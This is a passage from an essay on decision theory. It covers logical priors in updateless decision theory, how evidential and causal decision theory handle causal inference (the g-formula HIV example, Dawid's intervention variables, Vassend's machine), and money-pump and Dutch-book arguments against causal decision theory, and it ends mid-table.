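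Omega could replace its coin with such a question. Suppose it asks for $100 because the trillionth digit of π is even, and says it would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been odd. If the agent's prior gives "odd" a probability of p, a policy of paying is worth $10,000 × p − $100 × (1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 1%. Paying is therefore the better policy under a prior that leaves the question open, but refusing is better under a prior that already includes the digit or under the agent's present knowledge.

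*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* finds it hard to justify paying in this version. Someone might care about a world in which a coin landed differently, but there is no possible world in which this digit is odd. An agent that became updateless before learning the digit could pay because it is following its earlier policy, but an agent that always knew the digit doesn't have that reason.

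It is also unclear whether anyone can construct a suitable prior. The prior must include enough mathematics to work out what each policy would lead to, such as what Omega's model of the agent would predict. But if it includes too much, it will already settle the digit, or even what the agent will decide. The agent would then need logical counterfactuals to compare its options.

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski accepted that this might happen. He thought it would, in a sense, show only that nobody could make a sufficiently ignorant prior, not that decision theory had needed counterfactuals all along. He also thought it would be unfortunate, because good counterfactuals should be easier to construct if there is a strong independent reason to want them.

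This distinction matters less to an agent that has to act now. If no suitable prior exists, the agent needs logical counterfactuals, whatever the reason for the lack. But the distinction affects what counts as a good logical counterfactual. On Demski's view, it should give the answer that conditioning an ignorant enough prior would give, if such a prior existed. Physical causation wouldn't help here, because no event makes a digit of π even. So if Demski's preferred approach failed, that wouldn't by itself vindicate CDT.

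Wei Dai also has doubts about the need for logical counterfactuals. In a comment on *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, he says he declined to co-author the FDT paper because it relies on them. He thinks conditional probabilities over logical facts may be enough. By 2019, Demski had become less hopeful about finding the prior such probabilities need. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he notes that updateless choice requires a fixed prior, whereas the best available account of mathematical uncertainty describes how to revise beliefs as one thinks longer. He had spent much of his effort trying to turn that account into a fixed prior, and now thought this was probably bound to fail. *Coherent Care* still lists as an open question which mathematical truths the prior should include.

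A commenter on Soto's post proposed a compromise in which agents choose a policy using everything they have worked out but nothing they have observed. Such an agent pays after a coin toss but refuses after a calculation. It never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it doesn't need a prior that is uncertain about mathematics. Soto answered that the line between observing and calculating isn't sharp, and that other agents might gain an advantage by committing before they think. The commenter accepted that the proposal would give up some possible gains. It would also give up cooperation between the near-copies in the example above, once they had worked out what the ideal theory recommends.

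### Fitting the standpoint to the verdict

There are so many standpoints that a defender of Demski's conjecture could nearly always find one that gives the desired answer. It could be before the letter arrives in XOR blackmail, after learning the rules but before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, and before a certain calculation in the near-copy case. Conditional expected utility would then seem to succeed everywhere, but only because the defender had used the right answer to choose the standpoint.

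*How to not do decision theory backwards* explains what is wrong with this. A judgement that one should do something is a claim that there are good reasons to do it, so it can't also be one of those reasons. It can only help people find reasons, which they then have to assess separately. DiGiovanni cites a passage from *Smoking Lesion Steelman* as an example of fitting a theory to verdicts, and criticises the post on near-copies for assuming from the start that a good theory recommends cooperating.

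He finds two possible reasons for the twins to cooperate. One is that conditional expected utility is the right thing to maximise. The other is that an agent can in some sense bring about its copy's choice without physically causing it. He mentions Joe Carlsmith's argument for the first reason, that if physics fixes both the past and the future, making a difference to the past is no stranger than making a difference to the future. A causalist can reject that argument, but it doesn't depend on any view about what the twins should do.

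The choice of standpoint needs the same kind of support. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* does at least give a general rule, that the agent chooses its policy as soon as it comes into existence. This rule has three drawbacks that a defender of the conjecture can't avoid by moving the standpoint. Whether the agent pays Omega depends on how likely No-mega was at the start. The smoke-loving robots still abstain, because they have their preferences from the moment they exist. Updateless EDT and updateless CDT still differ whenever a prediction was made before the agent existed.

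Moving the standpoint further back would reduce these differences. Someone who chose the agent's policy before the predictor had studied anything would influence the prediction, and someone who chose it before the robots had preferences would learn nothing about those preferences. If the policy were chosen early enough, by someone whose decision had no hidden causes of its own, it would be evidence only about things it influences. The two ways of rating it would then always agree, but no agent inside the story can choose from that point.

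## Learning from data what an act will do

In each example so far, the probabilities were given. In practice an agent has to estimate them, often from records of what happened to other people, and that seems hard to do without causal knowledge. Two things can be correlated in such records without one causing the other, and EDT can seem to ignore this distinction.

This complaint conflates whether an agent needs causal knowledge to form its probabilities with whether the rule that turns those probabilities into a choice has to mention causes. Demski's conjecture is only about the rule. An evidentialist can accept that nobody could estimate what a drug does without thinking about causes, and still hold that the agent should then maximise conditional expected utility.

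### Two courses of a drug

In online debates about EDT, critics have supported the complaint with an example from HIV medicine. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* explains that before 2016, doctors started antiretroviral drugs only once a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had fallen below a threshold. Treatment raised the count, which influenced later treatment.

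This simplified version uses invented numbers. Researchers toss a coin for each of 1,600 patients to decide who gets an early course of a drug. Later, doctors check every patient for a symptom, such as a low cell count. They give a late course to 90% of the patients who have the symptom and 10% of those who don't. Half the patients are frail and half are robust, but nobody can tell which. Frail patients are more likely to have the symptom and more likely to die.

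A new patient now arrives from the same population. The doctor must prescribe both courses or neither, and won't get a chance to check for the symptom in between. The records show these deaths:

| | With the symptom | Without the symptom | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both courses | 126 of 180 (70%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 144 of 240 (60%) |
| No treatment | 36 of 60 (60%) | 36 of 180 (20%) | 72 of 240 (30%) |

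The drug helps both frail and robust patients, although it looks deadly. Without treatment, 80% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones die. Taking both courses lowers these rates to 70% and 10%. Giving both courses to the whole population would therefore cut the death rate from 50% to 40%.

The last column is misleading because the doctors gave the late course mainly to patients with the symptom, who are more often frail. This is called confounding, which occurs when something that affects the outcome also affects who gets the treatment. The usual remedy is to compare treatments separately among patients with and without the symptom, then average the results using the symptom's overall frequency. Half of all the patients have the symptom, so the adjusted death rate is 50% with both courses and 40% with neither, which still makes the drug look harmful.

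Comparing patients with the same symptom fails here because the early course changes what the symptom indicates about a patient's frailty. Without the early course, all the frail patients and half the robust ones develop the symptom. With it, only half the frail patients do. The comparison is therefore between treated patients who are all frail and untreated patients of whom a third are robust.

The early course and hidden health both affect the symptom, so holding the symptom fixed creates a correlation between them, just as the letter in XOR blackmail linked the termites to the homeowner's act. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* describes the same problem in a diabetes trial. Earlier treatment and an unmeasured risk factor both affected a blood measure called HbA1c, so ordinary adjustment for HbA1c would have biased the estimated effect of that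 treatment.

### The g-formula

The statistician James Robins developed a method that gets the right answer. Write a₀ and a₁ for the early and late treatments, l for whether the patient has the symptom, and y for death. Robins's g-formula is

Pr(y | do(a₀, a₁)) = Σ_l Pr(l | a₀) × Pr(y | a₀, l, a₁).

It uses the same death rates as before, but weights them by how common the symptom is among patients who had the same early treatment. That is 25% of those who had the early course and 75% of those who didn't. The results are:

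Both courses: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4

No treatment: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5

All three calculations use the same four death rates. They differ only in how common they take the symptom to be:

| | Both courses: symptom, deaths | No treatment: symptom, deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the symptom, Pr(l given a₀, a₁) | 75%, 60% | 25%, 30% |
| Simple adjustment, Pr(l) | 50%, 50% | 50%, 40% |
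| g-formula, Pr(l given a₀) | 25%, 40% | 75%, 50% |

With more rounds of treatment, the formula has one such factor for each measurement of the patient. In the general version in *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials*, the probability of each measurement depends on all earlier treatments and measurements.

*An introduction to g methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2016) says that Robins's methods work under less restrictive conditions than standard regression. But *gfoRmula*, which describes a software package for these calculations, says that the formula gives the effect of a treatment only under untestable assumptions, including that the researchers measured enough of what could confound the result. In the example, the formula works because the doctors had only the symptom to go on. It would fail if they had also noticed which patients looked ill and treated them more often.

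### The same records with a different history

The right-hand side of the g-formula contains only ordinary conditional probabilities, so an evidentialist can calculate it. But the records don't show that it is the right formula.

Suppose that the doctors had checked for the symptom before either course, given the early course to 25% of the patients with the symptom and 75% of those without it, and then given the late course as before. Suppose also that there is no hidden frailty, so patients with the same symptom status differ only in their treatment. All the numbers in the records could then be the same. But simple adjustment would now be correct and the drug would raise deaths from 40% to 50%, so the same frequencies would support the opposite advice because they arose differently.

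An evidentialist can answer that the doctor knows more than these frequencies. The doctor knows that a coin toss decided the early treatment, and long experience shows that coin tosses aren't correlated with facts that are already settled, such as a patient's existing symptoms. Since the early treatment and the symptom are strongly correlated in the records, the symptom can't have come first. This is a good answer, and it uses only evidence about correlations, though much of that evidence comes from outside the records.

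### Whose choices are in the records?

Evidentialists also object that the critic has used the wrong conditional probability. EDT uses the probability that this patient will die given that *this* doctor prescribes the drug. In the records, a late prescription was evidence of the symptom because the doctors had seen the symptom. The new doctor hasn't seen it, so deciding on both courses gives the doctor no evidence about it.

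The g-formula follows from this reply. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that the new patient dies given the doctor's plan is

Σ_l Pr(l | plan a₀, a₁) × Pr(y | plan a₀, a₁, and l).

Planning a late course gives no evidence about the symptom, so the first factor is Pr(l | a₀). If new patients resemble the recorded ones who had the same treatment and symptom, the doctor can take the second factor from the records. The sum is then the g-formula, and the doctor prescribes both courses. EDT gave the wrong answer only when the doctor assigned probabilities as if the new decision were another entry in the old records.

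*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that the information EDT needs is easier to collect than what CDT needs. EDT needs only records of what similar agents observed, what they did and how they fared in the same decision problem, whereas CDT needs data from interventions. The HIV records don't meet EDT's requirement for the new doctor, who hasn't observed what the earlier doctors observed. They would meet it for a doctor who saw the symptom before choosing the late course. Among patients who have the symptom after an early course, 70% die with a late course and 75% without one, and those figures correctly favour treatment.

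A commenter on Paul Christiano's *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist* describes a similar mismatch in prediction markets. People sometimes decide whether to support a policy by looking at market forecasts of what will happen if the government adopts it. But those forecasts depend on what the politicians' choice would reveal. If governments adopt a stimulus mainly when they expect a recession, for example, the market will link the stimulus with recessions. A voter's support for the stimulus is much weaker evidence that a recession is coming.

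Agents can avoid this mismatch by making their own records. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* considers the charge that an EDT agent would turn on its sprinklers to bring rain, because wet ground and rain are correlated. The post raises the question of how anyone knows that wet ground doesn't cause rain. They may have tried the sprinklers and found rain no more likely than usual, and an EDT agent with that experience has no reason to turn them on. The experience is reliable only if the agent didn't choose the days by looking at the sky, so a careful agent would choose them by tossing a coin.

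Critics respond that this reasoning borrows from causal theory. "Confounder" is a causal term, and deciding which frequencies carry over from the old doctors to the new one requires knowing what influenced each doctor. The standard definition of EDT includes none of this, and critics think an evidentialist who adds it has in effect become a causalist.

That last step doesn't follow. Using causal inference to predict what an act will do doesn't commit an agent to a causal theory of rational choice, just as using chemistry to predict what a drug will do doesn't commit a doctor to a chemical one. In Newcomb's problem, evidential and causal decision theorists agree on the whole causal story but still disagree about how it should guide the choice. The critics are right, though, that relying on causal inference takes away some of EDT's appeal, which was partly that it seemed to do without causation.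 If agents can't find the right conditional probabilities without a causal model, they still need causal knowledge to apply EDT's rule, even though the rule itself doesn't mention causation.

### An intervention as one more thing to condition on

A notation for causal models used in statistics makes the two theories look even closer. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid 2020) adds a variable F that records how the treatment T comes about. F = 1 means that someone imposes the treatment, F = 0 means that someone withholds it, and F = ∅, the "idle" setting, means that events take their usual course. Dawid credits Judea Pearl with pioneering such variables in 1993 and is puzzled that Pearl seems to have abandoned them soon afterwards.

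With this variable, an agent can use ordinary conditional probabilities in one model for both observations and interventions, without a separate symbol for interventions. In the barometer example, the probability of a storm is 0.8 given a low needle under the idle setting, and 0.31 given F = "push the needle down".

The causal assumptions become statements about independence. The simplest is that the outcome Y is independent of F given T, meaning that treated patients fare the same whether somebody imposed the treatment or it came about in the usual way. When this holds, observational records can be used directly to predict what an intervention would do. This assumption fails for the late course of the HIV drug, because patients who got that course in the usual way were sicker than average. But it holds among patients with the same early treatment and symptom, so the g-formula can use their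 death rates.

Dawid gives F no probability because the agent sets it, so F isn't quite an ordinary variable. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) shows that some steps in his proofs also need extra conditions, because certain combinations of interventions may make no sense. For example, if some patients would already have had the second treatment during the first stage, it may be meaningless to impose it on them later. The proofs work if treatments follow a time order and it is always possible to leave the last one to its usual course.

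Nothing in the model influences F, so choosing its value is no evidence about anything upstream. An EDT agent that treats its acts as settings of F therefore rates them as a CDT agent does. But the agent still has to decide whether its act is a setting of F or an ordinary event with causes of its own. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist treats taking one box as a setting of F, while an evidentialist treats it as something that last night's brain state helped to produce, as the story says. Glymour and Meek diagnosed this disagreement in 1994.

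Dawid treats decisions as settings of F from the start. In his example, someone with a headache is deciding whether to take aspirin. They need only two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one if they take the aspirin and one if they don't. They can estimate these from other people who did and didn't take it, as long as they regard those people's headaches as exchangeable with their own, meaning that swapping the cases around wouldn't change their expectations. Someone with an unusually severe headache would have to look for other severe cases. The person deciding could also use their own past headaches instead, and might get a different answer, so Dawid denies that there is a single objective distribution to find.

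He also objects to calling these distributions counterfactual, because they concern a new case, where supposing that one takes the aspirin doesn't yet contradict any fact. Decision theorists usually apply the word to what would happen under any available act, whether or not it is done. In their sense, his approach still relies on counterfactuals, but only the kind that data from similar cases can support.

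Dawid mentions one further assumption in a footnote. The person with the headache wants to know what would happen if they *were* to take the aspirin, but the records support predictions about someone *known* to have taken it. Dawid treats the two as the same, provided nothing else has been learned, and sees no serious dissent from doing so. The assumption is uncontroversial for headaches, but causalists reject it in Newcomb's problem.

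### A machine that is best left alone

Vassend argues that EDT has trouble with causal reasoning even when nothing like a predictor or a lesion is involved. Suppose a computer usually works but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. The owner has no exact probabilities, but does know that leaving the computer alone won't change how it behaves and that tinkering will make it worse. From these two claims, the owner can conclude that it is best to leave the computer alone. Vassend thinks that an evidentialist can't accept both claims.

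For example, suppose a machine has a valve that can be open or closed, and the pressure inside is equally likely to be high or low. The machine works exactly when the valve's position suits the pressure. Left alone, the valve is in the right position 90% of the time, so the machine works with probability 0.9. If someone forces the valve open or shut, its position no longer depends on the pressure, so the machine works with probability 0.5.

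CDT can accept both claims. The 0.9 figure describes the machine before anyone acts. Leaving the machine alone keeps every arrow in the causal graph, so the figure stays at 0.9. Forcing the valve removes the arrow from the pressure to the valve, and the figure falls to 0.5.

Now suppose that an act influences the machine only if it raises or lowers the probability that the machine works. The unconditional probability is an average over everything the agent might do. If the agent is 80% likely to leave the valve alone and 10% likely to force it each way, the average is

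0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.82.

Leaving the machine alone raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.9, so it no longer counts as changing nothing. Choosing different numbers doesn't help, because an average is below its highest term whenever a lower term has any weight. Conditioning on a hidden common cause, as the tickle defence does, doesn't help either, because the story doesn't contain one.

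The two claims can still both be true if the agent is certain to leave the machine alone, because the average is then exactly 0.9. Vassend's proof overlooks this case. The proof is meant to cover agents who have no probabilities for their own acts, and it requires only that their other beliefs be consistent with some such probabilities. This rules out, for example, a student who gives herself a 20% chance of passing whether or not she studies but also thinks she is 90% likely to pass. But an agent who accepts both claims about the machine meets the requirement, because those beliefs are consistent with a zero probability of tinkering. The proof therefore works only for agents who give tinkering a positive probability, though that includes most people who are seriously considering it.

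### What the inference needs

Even where the two claims conflict, EDT recommends the right act, since 0.9 is higher than 0.5. The machine is therefore not a counterexample to Demski's conjecture. Vassend objects that EDT can't explain how someone without exact probabilities reaches this conclusion, and holds that a complete theory of rational action should both identify the rational act and explain why it is rational.

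An evidentialist could say that leaving the machine alone raises the probability that it works. Vassend accepts that this is consistent with the claim about tinkering, but finds it odd that people would need opinions about their own future acts before they could have opinions about a computer. If a computer has frozen about once every three weeks, it seems natural to give it a 2/3 chance of getting through next week. Under EDT, the owner can't simply adopt that figure as the unconditional probability, because that probability also depends on how likely the owner is to tinker.

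This consequence seems less odd on reflection. The past record comes from weeks when nobody tinkered, so 2/3 is the probability that the computer gets through the week *given* that the owner leaves it alone. EDT uses that conditional probability, and the owner can take it straight from the record. If there is a 10% chance that the owner will open the case, anyone betting on the computer should take that into account, because it affects the unconditional probability that the computer gets through the week. The owner can choose without knowing that unconditional probability or any exact numbers, as long as they know that the computer is more likely to work if left alone than if tinkered with.

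Another option is to add the agent's act to the causal graph, with an arrow to the valve and three values: force it open, force it shut or leave it alone. One probability distribution then gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and EDT chooses correctly. Vassend objects that the agent must build this distribution from an earlier one, which describes the machine undisturbed, and that the difference between the two is causal. But the earlier distribution is the new one conditional on the agent leaving the valve alone, so the evidentialist needs only one. The objection does apply to an agent who has never seen anyone force the valve. That agent can get 0.5 only by working out what would happen if the valve stopped following the pressure, which is causal reasoning.

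Some evidentialists reply that EDT is only a theory of choice and needn't explain how acts affect a machine. Vassend answers that EDT must at least specify which conditional probabilities are legitimate. This is a fair demand, but it concerns how agents form their probabilities. It doesn't show that agents should use a causal rule once they have those probabilities.

Vassend also suggests why nobody had raised this problem before. In cases like Newcomb's problem, every option changes the causal graph in the same way, because taking one box and taking both boxes each cut the same arrow. Causalists who think in terms of interventions therefore tend to treat every decision as an intervention and overlook that people can also decide not to intervene.

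### What causality is to an evidentialist

Christiano thinks evidentialists already have all the causality they need. A causal graph implies that some variables are independent given others. For example, a barometer's needle and a storm are independent given the air pressure. Christiano argues that such statistical relationships are all that matters about causality when an evidentialist makes a decision. One can still ask why these relationships hold, but the answer wouldn't affect what to do.

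To connect this with CDT, he imagines a graph that includes the agent and all the computation behind its decision. EDT and CDT then agree if the agent's beliefs fit the independences in the graph and the agent rates each act given all the inputs to its decision. The agent can then delete everything upstream of the decision from the graph, including its own reasoning, which it could never have modelled in full.

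One commenter objected that different causal graphs can imply the same independences. If the needle controlled the pressure and the pressure caused the storm, the needle and the storm would still be independent given the pressure, and the weather records would look the same. But pushing the needle down would then raise the probability of a storm to 80%, whereas in reality it stays at 31%.

The reply in the comments is that the graphs stop being equivalent once they include the agent's decision. A decision to push the needle is correlated with storms if the needle controls the pressure, but not if the pressure controls the needle. An evidentialist can therefore distinguish the two graphs by a correlation that involves the agent's own acts.

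This works well for someone who has pushed a few needles at random. Someone who has never pushed one must predict the result, and other commenters asked where an evidentialist would get the causal graph to do so. An evidentialist might say that the graph summarises correlations from elsewhere, such as the experience that moving the hands of a clock doesn't change the time of day. That is plausible, but it makes causal models important, because they let an agent form conditional probabilities for acts that nobody has tried, which a list of past frequencies can't do.

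A commenter also doubted that an evidentialist could know the inputs to its decision without some causal knowledge. Someone answered that an agent has to know its inputs to make a decision at all. But it has to know only what it has observed, not everything that shapes its choice. According to another comment, the argument works for ordinary causal inference but is badly incomplete, because hidden inputs, like the preferences of Demski's robots, are central to the philosophical debate.

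Christiano's account also departs from CDT when two agents are identical, or when somebody predicts an agent accurately by reasoning about it. An EDT agent would then say that mathematical facts about its decision "cause" physical facts elsewhere, because the two are statistically related in the same way as ordinary causes and effects, whereas a CDT agent would ignore those correlations. The account explains why evidentialists can reason normally about drugs and barometers, but it won't persuade a causalist to cooperate with a twin.

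Another commenter pointed out that causality also matters for questions that aren't about anyone's decision. An agent may want to find out how two things affect each other before it plans to change either. Shpitser (2022) makes a similar point about statistics in a comment on Dawid's paper. Dawid sees causal inference as help with decisions, but researchers do many studies mainly to establish a relationship of scientific interest. This is a good reason for science to keep causal language, but it doesn't settle which decision rule an agent should use.

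Some philosophers explain causation itself in terms of evidence and choice. Fernandes argues in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation* that causal relations correspond to the evidential relations people need when they decide on one thing in order to achieve another. Price (2011) starts from Newcomb problems and defends a modest subjectivism about causation, and Vassend notes that a later paper by Price treats causal probability as a kind of evidential probability. On views like these, causal knowledge is already evidential, so evidentialists can use causal models without borrowing from a rival theory. But in Newcomb's problem, deciding on one box is excellent evidence of the million. Philosophers who hold such a view must say either that this is the wrong kind of evidence for someone making a decision, or that taking one box causes the million to be there.

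## Bets against agents whose causal and conditional expectations differ

An agent with good probabilities can still give an act a causal expected utility that differs from the utility it expects to get if it does the act. Several authors have argued that this is a mistake, usually by describing someone who could make money from the difference.

### An opponent who always wins

In 2018 Demski gave an example based on matching pennies. An agent and an opponent each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The opponent sees the agent's coin before choosing, so the agent always gets 0.

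Demski's CDT agent treats the opponent's coin as fixed while it compares its own options. If it expects to show heads, it expects the opponent to show heads too, so tails looks better, and the reverse holds if it expects to show tails. It ends up undecided and rates each act at 1/2, but gets 0 every time. If it can also refuse to play and get 1/4 for certain, it still plays, because it rates playing at 1/2, and it still gets 0. An EDT agent rates playing at 0, so it takes the 1/4.

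A causalist should object that this agent has its causal facts wrong. An opponent who sees the coin reacts to it, so the opponent's choice is an effect of the agent's, and ordinary CDT would also rate playing at 0. Demski, whose framework allowed any counterfactuals, also blamed the result on bad ones. But the objection fails if the opponent predicts the coin instead of seeing it, because the prediction then comes before the agent's choice and ordinary CDT holds it fixed.

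Demski proposed that nobody should be able to correct an agent's counterfactual predictions systematically. Anyone watching this agent could improve its predictions by lowering them all from 1/2 to 0. A causalist can answer that the agent uses the 1/2 only to compare its options, not as a forecast, since it already knows that it will get 0 whichever coin it shows. That answer is hard to accept once the agent can take money for refusing to play, because it then turns down that money for a game in which it knows it will get 0.

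### A seller who predicts the buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) applies the same idea to a sale. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Any box he buys contains money with probability 0.25, so buying it is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. CDT uses the unconditional probability that each box contains money. At least one box is always full, so the two probabilities add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 0.5. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. A CDT buyer therefore buys it and loses $0.25 on average, and after paying he too believes that the box is probably empty.

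Buyers do worse on average than people who decline, even when both face the same boxes. Causalists therefore can't give the reply they give in Newcomb's problem, that evidentialists get richer only because their boxes contain more money. Suppose that half of all buyers take each box, and that when the seller is wrong about a buyer, she has predicted the other box. When only the second box is full, 75% of buyers take the first and lose $1, and 25% take the second and gain $2. They lose $0.25 on average, while someone who declines loses nothing. Causalists also can't appeal to the advice of a friend who has seen inside the boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that the friend would advise taking both boxes. Here, the friend would advise buying a full box, but the buyer doesn't know which one that is.

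The bet works even if, as a causalist could argue, nobody can predict a buyer this well, because the seller only has to do slightly better than chance. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put in $2.02 instead of $3. CDT still assigns one of the boxes an expected gain of at least a cent after the price, but the buyer loses about a cent on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program for rock-paper-scissors that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

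The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing to simply choosing. If the seller can also watch him and empty both boxes when he tosses the coin, CDT recommends against tossing it.

Ratifiability doesn't help, because none of the three options is ratifiable. A buyer who knows he will take one box would rather have the other, and a buyer who knows he will decline expects both boxes to be full. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it is more promising to let the buyer consider several probability distributions and rate each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He would then decline to buy a box but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

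Attitudes to risk may matter too. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, discusses similar cases by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, and shows that CDT recommends the risky option only to agents who are risk-neutral. Causalists can therefore either let agents be risk-averse or reject the intuition that one should play safe as resting on irrational risk aversion. But the buyer here is stipulated to be risk-neutral, and he still loses money on average by buying.

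### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the story so that the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. A CDT buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects the purchase to lose him $0.25. He therefore pays, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An EDT agent that expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

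Causalists are used to changing their minds in Newcomb's problem, where they would commit to one box before the scan but take both afterwards, when they can no longer influence the contents. EDT changes its advice in a similar way when both boxes are transparent, and evidentialists explain this by what the agent learns from seeing inside. Neither explanation applies to the buyer's change of mind between Monday and Tuesday. The prediction already exists on Monday, and he learns nothing new before Tuesday. He rates buying a box differently on Tuesday only because it has become his present choice.

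Ahmed has argued that the usual case for two-boxing should also rule out such sequences. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, he thinks that whatever supports the rule against choosing an act known to be worse than an identifiable alternative also supports applying that rule to series of choices. Paying the $0.20 breaks the extended rule, because refusing both offers is an identifiable alternative that costs nothing.

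Some bets of this kind fail. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz examines one of Ahmed's bets. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a predictor foresaw it and pays $1 if the predictor didn't. The agent may then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. The agent trusts the predictor and will take the bet, so pressing the button guarantees a total loss of $0.50. CDT still recommends pressing if the agent thinks the predictor probably predicted a press.

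Schwarz replies that this belief should change as the agent deliberates. An agent that has settled on not pressing expects the predictor to have foreseen this, and expects to gain $0.50. That choice is stable and better than any other stable state, so a version of CDT that selects the best stable state avoids the loss. This is a good defence against Ahmed's bet, but it doesn't help with the seller's boxes, where none of the buyer's three options is stable.

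### Betting before and during the choice

Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) tries to turn any gap between an agent's causal and conditional expectations into a Dutch book. It uses Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus case. Death has an appointment book, written weeks ago, that reliably names the city where the agent will be. The agent can stay in Damascus or run to Aleppo. A CDT agent is undecided, and its causal expectation is that it will escape half the time.

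A bookmaker lets the agent combine its choice of city with a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if it survives. The agent calculates a causal expected gain of 0.5 from this bet, so it accepts. Immediately after the choice, the bookmaker offers to pay the agent 0.5 if the agent agrees to pay back 3 if it survives. The agent is now sure that Death is waiting, so it accepts. The two payments for surviving cancel out, and the agent loses 0.5 overall.

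A commenter pointed out that adding a bet to the options might change which act the agent prefers. In 2020 Demski gave a more general version that starts with a bet made before the choice. Suppose the agent might do an act *a* whose causal expected utility, c, is higher than its conditional expected utility, e. The bookmaker sells the agent a contract that pays c − U if the agent does *a* and is void otherwise, where U is the utility the agent actually gets. If c − U is negative, the agent pays the bookmaker U − c.

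Before it chooses, the agent treats its future act like any other uncertain event, so it values the contract at Pr(*a*) × (c − e), which is positive. While choosing, it uses causal expectations. If it considers doing *a*, the contract is worth c − c = 0, and if it considers anything else, the contract is void, so it will sell the contract back for any positive price. If e is higher than c, the bookmaker reverses the signs.

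Suppose the buyer in the earlier story is equally likely to take either box, and never declines. Taking the first box has a causal expected utility of $0.50 and a conditional one of −$0.25. The contract then pays him $1.50 if he takes the first box and finds it empty, and costs him $1.50 if he takes it and finds it full. He values it as follows:

Before choosing: 0.5 × (0.75 × $1.50 − 0.25 × $1.50) = $0.375

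While considering the first box: 0.5 × $1.50 − 0.5 × $1.50 = $0

The bookmaker can sell him the contract for $0.20 and buy it back for $0.10, making $0.10 whatever he does.

One might object that the agent learns which box he is taking between buying the contract and selling it back. Demski answers that the agent makes no new observation in that time and sells the contract back whichever box he considers, so he shouldn't have bought it.

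A commenter raised a more serious difficulty. Suppose the agent does *a* only when its intended act misfires, and selling the contract is part of that intended act. After a misfire the agent still holds the contract, which is worth something only in that case, so the agent doesn't face a sure loss. Demski replied that he was judging CDT's advice, and CDT would recommend selling the contract even when the agent does *a*. His reply preserves the argument as a criticism of CDT, but the argument no longer shows that an agent following CDT would lose money.

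The argument applies to any rule that rates acts by counterfactuals, including FDT. In the near-copy case, FDT rates cooperating at $500,000, while the conditional expected utility of cooperating is $820,000, and a bookmaker could use that gap in the same way. The possible loss shrinks as the act becomes less probable, and disappears if the agent is certain not to take it. Demski took the argument to show that good counterfactuals should agree with conditional probabilities, not that EDT is better than CDT.

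### The collapse lemma

A result that Gibbard and Harper proved in their classic paper on CDT helps to explain the bookmaker's profit. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, sets out the proof. Write *a* □→ s for "if *a* were done, s would be true". Assume that whenever the agent does *a*, this counterfactual is true exactly when s is true. Then

Pr(*a* □→ s | *a*) = Pr((*a* □→ s) and *a*) ÷ Pr(*a*) = Pr(s and *a*) ÷ Pr(*a*) = Pr(s | *a*).

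Once an agent learns that it has done *a*, its causal expectation for *a* becomes the conditional one. But CDT bases the choice on the unconditional probability of the counterfactual, which the agent will no longer hold once it has acted.

Fusco applies the lemma to a case by Andy Egan. Mary wants to shoot a dictator, but only if she will hit him. She may have a brain lesion that makes people murderous and also spoils their aim. She doubts that she has it, so CDT may advise her to shoot. But if she shoots, she probably has the lesion and will miss. Egan thinks that she shouldn't shoot, and that she should base her decision on the probability that she would hit him if she shot, *given* that she shoots. By the lemma, this equals the conditional probability that EDT uses. Egan also accepts two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but his rule would recommend taking one box there.

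The collapse still occurs with David Lewis's counterfactuals about chances, which are weaker than Gibbard and Harper's. Fusco says a causalist could conclude that Egan's argument restates the evidentialist's old one. Fusco prefers to question whether agents should revise their beliefs about such counterfactuals by ordinary conditioning.

The lemma covers only the act the agent learns it has done, and doesn't settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Someone who takes one box and is sure of the million can still think that taking both would have brought $1,001,000. The lemma therefore doesn't answer the causalist's main objection to one-boxing.

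### When the past and the laws fix the act

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together settle what everyone does. Had someone acted differently, either the past would have been different or something would have broken the laws. Yet few people think that raising an arm influences the past or the laws. Ahmed used this problem to design bets that involve no predictor but for which causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the wrong choice.

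Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives the payoffs for one such bet. An agent who is certain of determinism can raise an arm or keep it down. P is the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that the arm stays down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
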